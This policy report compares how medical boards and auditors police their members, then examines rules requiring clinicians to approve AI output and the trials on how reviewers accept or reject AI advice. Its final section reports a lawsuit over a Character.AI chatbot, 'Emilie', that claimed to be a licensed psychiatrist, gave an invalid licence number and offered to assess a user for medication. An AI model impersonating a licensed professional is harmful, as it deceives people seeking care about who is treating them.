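Public Citizen, the consumer group that backed the call to suspend Utah's pilot, ranks medical boards by how often they take serious action against doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* uses the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of penalties and malpractice payments that the public can't search by name. They counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking or restricting a licence, but left out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable.

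| Board | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Actions per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (highest) | 96.7 | 53,110 | 1.82 |
| California* | 113.3 | 155,684 | 0.73 |
| Utah* | 4.7 | 12,736 | 0.37 |
| Pennsylvania* | 14.3 | 55,824 | 0.26 |
| Indiana (lowest) | 5.3 | 32,017 | 0.17 |
| All boards | 1,245 | | 0.81 |

*A separate board licenses osteopathic doctors in these states.

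Ohio's rate was almost eleven times that of neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to believe that Ohio's doctors behave eleven times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. The national total of serious actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023.

The Federation of State Medical Boards has long discouraged such rankings, because boards work under different laws and with different budgets. The method has other weaknesses. A doctor licensed in three states is counted in all three, and a few more or fewer actions can change a board's rank sharply. Wyoming rose from 37th to 13th by taking three more actions a year. Some boards also report late, which could make them look more lenient than they are.

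John Harris, an obstetrician whose separate study of the same data bank found wide variation, conceded in Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* that "we don't know what the 'right' rate" of discipline is. Oshel and Steinbrook don't claim to know it either. Their ranking is good evidence that boards are inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether Indiana is too lenient or Ohio too harsh. A better test is what boards do about doctors whom someone else has already identified as a problem.

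### Doctors with a record

By the end of 2023, 9,837 American doctors had five or more malpractice payments on record since 1990. According to Oshel and Steinbrook, 75 per cent of them had never faced medical board action of any kind.

Doctors' associations reply that a malpractice payment proves little. T. Michael Preston, who ran Maryland's medical society, told Claims Journal (2005) that neither a suit nor a payout is a good indicator of a doctor's quality. Insurers sometimes settle baseless claims because defending them would cost more, according to people in the liability industry cited by AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety. Patients also sue surgeons more often than family doctors. These are good reasons not to punish a doctor for one payment but weaker reasons to ignore five, and a board can investigate without punishing anyone. When Preston made his objection, the Massachusetts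 board was already reviewing every doctor with three payments in a decade.

Payments are also concentrated. Researchers at Stanford Law School found that doctors with more than one paid claim, about 2 per cent of the profession, accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all paid claims. These doctors were no more likely to relocate than their colleagues, although the researchers had expected them to move to places where nobody knew them. Many instead went into practice alone, with no partner to notice their mistakes. The Hospitalist reports that the odds of moving into solo practice were nearly 150 per cent higher for doctors with five or more claims than for doctors with none.

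Hospitals' own decisions are harder to dismiss as evidence than malpractice payments, because other doctors make them. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted or removed 17,054 doctors' right to practise on their premises for more than 30 days. State boards had taken some action, even if only a reprimand, against 51.8 per cent of these doctors. Colleagues had judged 933 doctors an immediate threat to health or safety, and about 430 of those had no board action on record. Some may have retired or had cases pending, but that is unlikely to explain so many.

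Part of the trouble is that boards don't look for reports on their doctors. The data bank will alert a board within 24 hours of receiving a new report, for $2.50 per doctor a year, so a board with 30,000 doctors would pay $75,000 a year. In 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled any doctors. The AMA has opposed letting the public search the data bank, and in 1993 called for abolishing it.

### What the Bristol and Shipman inquiries found

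In Britain, two scandals led the government to base policy on the charge that professions were too lenient with their own members. The first concerned heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, between 30 and 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Colleagues had raised concerns as early as 1986. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990 and then collected figures, but the surgery did not formally stop until 1995. The General Medical Council (GMC) struck off the senior surgeon and the chief executive, also a doctor, in 1998.

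The inquiry panel described a "club culture" in which the clinicians "had no one to satisfy but themselves". The Royal College of Surgeons thought that a government advisory group or the hospital was monitoring the results, while the advisory group thought the college or the health authorities were. The panel proposed a new council to oversee the General Medical Council and the other regulators.

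The Bristol children's heart surgery scandal is weaker evidence against professional control than people often assume. A doctor raised the alarm, and outsiders failed as well. An official at the Department of Health missed a chance to investigate in July 1994, and the department had held a national database of hospital deaths since the start of the decade without recognising how it could be used. The department's independence from the profession did not help, because nobody had the job of reading the figures.

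The second scandal damaged the GMC more. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered around 250 patients over 20 years, according to the UK Government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007). In 1976, a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions for an opioid he was addicted to. The GMC sent him a warning and let him keep practising.

Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman Inquiry, reviewed 23 years of the General Medical Council's (GMC's) work on complaints. In The Independent's summary, she thought doctors were too focused on "looking after their own". The Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1* explains that a doctor who screened complaints could dismiss one only if a lay screener agreed. But this safeguard covered only the complaints that GMC staff passed on, and in 2003 the staff closed 65 per cent of complaints themselves, according to the Health Professions Council's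 *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005). Smith wanted to end elected doctors' majority on the council and have an independent body decide cases.

Smith's criticism concerned how the GMC handled the complaints it did receive, so it holds even if no regulator would have caught Shipman. Some doctors argued that none would have, and they may be right. They also argued that Shipman was unique, but the GMC's president, Graeme Catto, accepted in *Building on the GMC's achievements* (2005) that the case held general lessons, among them some professionals' reluctance to admit that a colleague might be dangerous.

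Replacing the elected council with an appointed one did not solve the problem. The later inquiry into Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who performed unnecessary operations, concluded that the regulatory system was still failing to protect the public (Case, 2025, *Doctors Behaving Badly*). Case also studied 40 judgments from 2017 to 2024 in which regulators had appealed to a court against a decision about a doctor because they considered it too lenient. All but six involved dishonesty, sexual misconduct or both. This outside check is therefore rarely used for poor clinical work, the category into which careless use of AI would usually fall.

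### How auditors lost control of their own inspections

Auditing comes closest to testing what happens when a profession loses the power to police its own members. An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. From the late 1970s, American auditors of listed companies checked one another through peer review. Every three years, each firm hired another to examine its internal procedures and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board supervised the system, but the profession funded the board.

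Critics pointed out that no large accounting firm had ever failed a peer review. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte announced that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had passed its review. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified accountants. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Firms that audit private companies still undergo peer review for that work.

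Peer review had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005) that small firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. Reviewers could evidently tell weak small firms from good ones, even if they never failed one of the largest firms.

### Whether outside inspection improved audits

Comparing audits before and after 2002 would prove little, because the same law changed much else and Andersen's collapse frightened auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) instead compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, before and after inspections began. Foreign companies listed in the United States must follow American rules, but China and, for years, several European countries refused to let the board's inspectors in.

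One measure was how often auditors warned that a client might not survive the coming year. As an invented example, suppose both groups of auditors issue such warnings to 5 per cent of clients before inspections begin. Afterwards the rate is 8 per cent where inspectors can visit and 6 per cent where they can't. The rate rose by 1 percentage point without inspections, so inspections account for 2 points of the 3-point rise in the first group.

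Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection issued these warnings more often than other auditors did, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed in these ways before inspections started. The drop in signs of manipulation suggests that the audits themselves improved, since more warnings alone could reflect greater caution.

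In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to be warned by their next auditor that they might not survive. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), they found that firms failed more clients' financial controls after inspectors criticised their work in that area. The increase was among clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, which is better evidence of improved auditing than a rise in warnings alone.

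Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in company profits once the PCAOB had begun inspecting the auditor, as one would expect if investors trusted the numbers more.

The improvement had drawbacks. DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose after critical inspections, and small companies lost some of their cheaper auditors. The public may also learn less than it did under peer review, because the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the auditors* (2010) that clients did not seem to use the new reports when choosing a firm. The board was also vulnerable to industry influence. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the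 audits the board planned to inspect. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this in 2019.

Moving the power to police auditors outside the profession therefore seems to have worked moderately well, though with drawbacks. But the board Congress created still relies on accountants' expertise. Many of its inspectors are experienced auditors who no longer work for the firms they inspect.

### The audit board in 2026

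The same independence has exposed the PCAOB to politics. The SEC has replaced most of the board's members, and the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the four largest accounting firms (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called a 9.4 per cent cut in the board's 2026 budget an "initial step in refocusing" it (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). In November, the board approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than its 2025 budget.

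The PCAOB is also moving to loosen its rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a June proposal to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August, the board planned to close the office that represented investors, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

The board's leaders say they will concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and on violations that threaten investors. A cheaper programme aimed at the right targets might find as much, but it is too early to tell. The studies that support outside inspection examined the board when it was better funded, so their results may not apply to it now.

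### Whether strict entry rules improve the work

The evidence is thin for one defence professions might offer, that they guarantee quality at the start by admitting only people who are fit to practise. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, the Obama White House's 2015 review of the research, found that stricter licensing went with better quality or safety in only 2 of the 12 studies it examined, and with higher prices in 9 of 11. One of the studies behind this conclusion was Kleiner and Kudrle's comparison of Air Force recruits' teeth. Recruits were a good choice because the Air Force examined all of them, including those who had rarely seen a dentist and would be missing from dentists' files.

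*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, uses data from an online marketplace for home repairs. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and there was less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. Customers also paid far more attention to reviews than to licences. This is weak evidence about medicine, because customers can judge a painted wall more easily than a diagnosis.

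John Barrios's *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) concerns accountants, whose work is harder to judge. States had gradually raised the education requirement for a licence to 150 hours of college credit, in effect a fifth year. Barrios found that fewer people entered the profession, including fewer of the strongest candidates, and that accountants licensed under the new rule had no better careers than other accountants. Since 2025, many states have created a route to a licence without the extra year.

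Kleiner and Evan Soltas give licensing somewhat more credit in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023). If a licence improved the work enough, customers would keep buying at the higher price. They estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 per cent of the price increase, so customers valued the licence but still lost on balance. They studied occupations that some states license and others don't, so the estimate doesn't cover doctors or lawyers.

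Most of this research compares strict rules with less strict ones, so it provides little evidence about having no rules at all. A licence could save lives where it set the first minimum standard, as it did for midwives. Measures of average quality can also miss rare disasters. But the studies do undermine the idea that a profession can make up for weak discipline by making its entry rules ever stricter.

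### Strict at the door, lenient inside

The same interest can produce both protectionism and leniency, though the two charges sound contradictory. Current members have already passed the entrance exam, so making it harder only shields them from competition. Discipline can end a current member's livelihood, and board members may know that person or fear the same treatment. *Policing the profession?*, a study of British medical regulation, describes the older system as "club regulation", in which colleagues dealt with poor work informally and put good relations within the profession first. Allensworth, who counted America's licensing boards, makes both charges in her 2025 book *The Licensing Racket*.

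Accountants fit the pattern well. Their national association campaigned to require a fifth year of college during a period when none of the largest firms failed peer review.

Self-interest can't fully explain lenient discipline, though. Doctors hold most of the seats on both Ohio's and Indiana's medical boards, yet one board disciplines at eleven times the rate of the other. In Law and Hansen's study, better-staffed boards took more action, so some lenient boards may lack investigators, and more funding would help them whether or not doctors held the majority.

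### What this predicts for AI

If professions treat AI as they have treated people, they will strictly limit systems that work without a member of the profession and lightly supervise members' own use. The first half of this prediction has largely come true. The AMA opposes AI as an independent prescriber, and Utah's medical board wanted the renewal pilot suspended. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 with the support of the state's social workers' association. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks but may not let it make treatment decisions, so the law restricts members as well as outsiders.

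The evidence on members' own use is mixed. In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors who used AI rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024, and they generally did not need a board's permission. But the six psychology regulators all hold psychologists responsible for work done with AI, and in Washington state the AMA wanted to limit doctors' responsibility while the medical commission did not. The prediction fits associations, which answer to members, better than it fits boards.

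A rule that holds doctors responsible matters only if someone enforces it, and the record of enforcement is discouraging. Utah's main medical board ranked 48th of 54 for serious discipline. The state's licensing division shares responsibility for that ranking, so neither side of the dispute over the pilot has a strong record of policing doctors. Careless use of AI will also be harder to catch than most misconduct. When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, the other side has a strong incentive to check them, and judges rather than bar associations have imposed most of the penalties so far. But a patient whose doctor signs a faulty AI recommendation without reading it may never learn that software was involved, and medical boards mostly wait for complaints.

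Audit inspectors review work without waiting for complaints. A medical board could likewise have doctors from elsewhere review a sample of each clinic's AI-assisted decisions every year, checking them against the full records. Utah plans to have doctors check a sample of the software's prescription renewals in the last phase of the pilot, but it has announced no similar check on the refills that doctors approve themselves.

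## Whether requiring a professional's approval makes AI safer

Most American rules on clinical AI require professional approval, meaning that a licensed person must review the system's output before it takes effect. The rules rely on a doctor's signature as evidence of that review, but medical boards seldom find out whether the doctor read the recommendation before signing it. Approval makes AI safer only if reviewers prevent more harm by catching its mistakes than they cause by overruling it when it is right. Recent trials give some idea of how often reviewers do each.

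### What the laws require

Texas has a broad version of the rule. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient and personally review everything the AI produces before making a clinical decision, according to Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

Other states have concentrated on insurers. By August 2025, Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota had barred insurers from using software to refuse payment for care without a clinician's review, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*. Insurers turn down about a quarter of requests to approve a treatment in advance, and critics suspected them of using AI to keep refusals high. Doctors, who lose working time to appeals, pushed for these laws, and the California Medical Association sponsored California's. Most of the laws still let insurers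 use AI to approve requests faster.

Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy still lets AI draft a treatment plan if a therapist reviews and approves it. But a therapist may not let AI counsel clients or detect their emotions, even if the therapist reads every word. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

*Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), prepared for California's licensing board for therapists, described similar measures in other states. Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's and limits therapists to using AI for administrative work. Bills in Pennsylvania and Florida borrowed Illinois's distinction between supporting tasks and therapy itself. *House Bill 1720* (Yancey, 2026) proposed that Mississippi adopt nearly the same ban and let licensing boards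 discipline therapists who broke it. The professions broadly agree with these legislators. Five national counselling organisations have published guidance on AI, and all five want AI to support a counsellor's judgement, not replace it.

### Doctors who reject correct advice

The evidence least favorable to requiring a professional's approval comes from tests on written cases. In several of these tests, AI alone did better than doctors who used it.

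| Test | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (GPT-4, reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 (accuracy) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on how they worked together | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 (GPT-5, kidney cases) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The GPT-4 trial tested a model that is now several generations old, but later trials with better models found the same gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group first answered by themselves, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could change their answers.

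The doctors' first answers were wrong 178 times when GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these answers but rejected or overlooked GPT-5's correct suggestion in the other 93 cases. Wrong suggestions led them to change only 1 of 69 correct answers. Bentegeac and colleagues think that a doctor's ability to recognise a correct suggestion may now matter more than the model's accuracy.

Working with AI can also take longer. In a trial described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

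A doctor seeing a real patient has to find the relevant facts, which a written case already contains. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. The models in those studies were older, but newer results are also mixed. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's latest diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that this was a simulation. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that AI did better than less experienced clinicians on real skin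 lesions but worse than expert dermatologists. A rule that lets any licensed doctor overrule the software doesn't account for this difference in expertise.

### Fewer radiologists for each mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence, because researchers can follow thousands of women and see who turns out to have cancer. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to one in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. About nine in ten of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

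The main worry about AI-supported screening was that it would miss more cancers, which would then appear before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, is unlikely. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms.

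*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, reports that radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. In a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.7 per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, without more women being recalled for further tests.

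A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing one of two readers but not both. In a study in Córdoba, Spain, no human read the roughly two-thirds of mammograms that AI classed as low risk. According to cancer.fr (2026), this cut radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8 per cent. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady. The extra recalls are very unlikely to have come from the unread mammograms, since the AI had classed those as low risk.

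One Spanish study is not enough to justify removing radiologists everywhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, found good evidence for using AI as a second reader but not for replacing radiologists with it. Because accuracy varied so much between studies, the review also concluded that each screening programme should test the software on its own mammograms. Britain is now testing AI as the second reader for 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

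### AI that checks the clinician

In a trial in Kenya, the software reviewed the clinician's work instead. Clinical officers with three years' training see patients by themselves at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a tool based on GPT-4o, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The tool read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer says she would have missed a baby's heart defect without it.

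The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and found no clear benefit to their health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. Experts who read a sample of the notes found that officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study at the same clinics, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool. Better decisions may make little difference to patients' health when most of them would have recovered anyway.

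The officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts judged the tool's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of 1,000 red alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent of these cases and partly in 57.3 per cent. The experts considered 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

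The trial was too small to detect rare harms. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Penda already audited its clinics regularly, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. Still, the trial shows that AI can check clinicians' decisions without taking them over. The tool cost 4 cents a patient, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

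### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of trusting the software when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Real software makes far fewer mistakes than this, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in hospitals.

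Software can also mislead by failing to raise an alarm. Ten British screening readers looked at the same 60 examinations with and without AI. When they used the AI, their typical detection rate for cancers it had missed fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received faulty advice still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that junior staff are more easily misled. In one experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as badly when they thought it came from a human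 expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

The French doctors may have resisted wrong suggestions so well because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. No study has directly tested that explanation. A hospital could easily adopt the practice, but it would lose most of AI's time savings because doctors would do all the work first. The format of the AI's advice also made a large difference overall in the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, but doctors who saw the model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses did not do significantly better than doctors without AI.

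### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI system's mistakes but also overrules some of its correct decisions. The table shows how often the reviewer can overrule correct decisions before review does more harm than good, assuming that overruling a correct decision is as harmful as missing a mistake.

| Invented example: AI's mistakes per 1,000 decisions | Mistakes the reviewer prevents | Correct decisions | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can wrongly overrule before review does net harm |
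|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 980 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 998 | 0.1% |

As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A doctor who rightly overruled a system that was wrong a fifth of the time may do harm by being just as suspicious of a more accurate successor.

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. If missing a dangerous prescription does ten times as much harm as refusing a safe one, review is worthwhile as long as the doctor in the second row wrongly refuses less than about 10 per cent of safe prescriptions. Requiring approval is therefore easier to justify for decisions that could kill or permanently injure someone, even if the software is usually right.

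### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work without the software, and using the software may weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2020 trial, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients when AI highlighted possible growths on the screen, and in 40.4 per cent without it. Sánchez also reports a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before their centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

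The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. It also does not show whether the loss lasts. But *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Some of these skills may no longer be needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Better technology later let them treat many complications without opening it. His argument applies where technology takes over the task completely, but not where a law keeps a doctor in place to catch the technology's mistakes, because that doctor still needs the old skill. States that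 require approval should therefore want doctors to do some of the work without AI and test how well they do it, as Sánchez also suggests.

### When approval helps and when it only moves the blame

Approval is most useful when the reviewer has information the software lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient or read the full medical record can catch a mistake that is undetectable from the software's summary alone. In Utah's early reviews, doctors saw only what the software had collected, so they added less than they could have.

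A professional's approval is also more useful when checking is quick. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended reasoning, though no trial has tested the idea.

Requiring a professional's approval will mostly add delay if the professional sees the same information as a more accurate AI system and has less time to consider it. Reading low-risk mammograms may be an example, if other trials confirm the result from Córdoba.

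A doctor who approves one case at a time can also miss a pattern of mistakes, even an obvious one. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false.

In such cases a doctor's signature mainly determines who gets blamed. Illinois holds therapists fully responsible for the output of any AI tool they use. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Making reviewers liable gives them a reason to be careful, but if it also protects the developer,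 the only party that can fix the software has less reason to do so.

### Rules that look too strict or too lax

The insurance laws fit the evidence best. It makes sense to let software approve requests but require a clinician for refusals, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can keep a patient from treatment. The laws are probably too lax about how clinicians review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in batches after a computer program flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A regulator could find rushed reviews by measuring how long reviewers spend and how often they disagree with the software, and slipping in a few test cases with known mistakes.

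Texas applies the same duty to every AI recommendation, which is probably too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. If a radiologist approves a list of mammograms marked "low risk" without opening them, it is unclear whether that counts as reviewing the AI's output. If it doesn't, Texas forbids a method that found more cancers in Spain. If it does, an equally brief check might satisfy the law when software recommends a dangerous drug. A better rule would require a full, independent check for dangerous decisions and only regular sampling for low-risk ones.

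Illinois's law seems too strict about supervised AI and too lax about unsupervised AI. A therapist may not let a chatbot counsel a client between sessions, even if the therapist reads the whole conversation and can step in. Yet the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and makers of general chatbots may argue that the exemption covers them. People in distress could then still use a chatbot alone but not one that a therapist monitors. California regulates unsupervised use directly by requiring companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. Illinois's ban is easier to defend for people at risk of suicide, because one bad answer could be fatal.

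The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who would otherwise get no care. Nearly every trial described here compared AI with a professional, or one professional with another, and every patient in the Kenyan trial saw a clinical officer. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It compared a therapy chatbot with a waiting list in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and the chatbot's users improved more. But the team had built the chatbot, and its staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial is evidence for the kind of supervised service that Illinois forbids rather than for AI on its own.

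States could gather the missing evidence by running trials among people who already lack a doctor's care. Utah, for example, could offer prescription renewals by software to a randomly chosen half of the applicants who have no regular doctor, help the other half find an appointment, and count how many in each group run out of medicine or end up in hospital. If the group offered software renewals did better even though nobody approved each renewal, requiring approval for people like them would be too strict.

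## Which bodies have legal power over AI companies

Utah could run such a trial because its AI office can waive licensing rules for a company. Few other bodies have that much power. A medical board may be right that a doctor should approve every renewal, but a software company with no medical licence can ignore the board unless a law applies to the company itself. Several laws apply to these companies, but each covers only part of what they do.

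### Licensing boards and people without a licence

A board acting against anyone without a licence has to rely on the law against unlicensed practice. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), that board, which licenses therapists and social workers, can fine an unlicensed person up to $5,000 and, if the head of its parent department agrees, ask a court to order the person to stop. It can also order someone who advertises without a licence to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement.

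These powers are suited to an individual who opens an office and practices without a license. A company with millions of users could treat a $5,000 fine as a minor expense, so only the court order is a serious threat. Unlicensed-practice law can also only prohibit, so a board can use it to stop a chatbot but not to make the company test the chatbot first.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

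On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and its medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The service lets people talk to AI characters that other users have created. It has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold licences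 in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which predates chatbots and forbids any person to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The board can ask a court to stop the practice without showing that anyone was injured. The state argues in its petition that the company itself practised medicine by letting a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor talk to the public. Because a company is a person in law, this avoids OpenAI's argument in the Nippon Life case that a chatbot is a tool and not a person. The state's Shapiro Administration announced that it wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind the company while the case continued.

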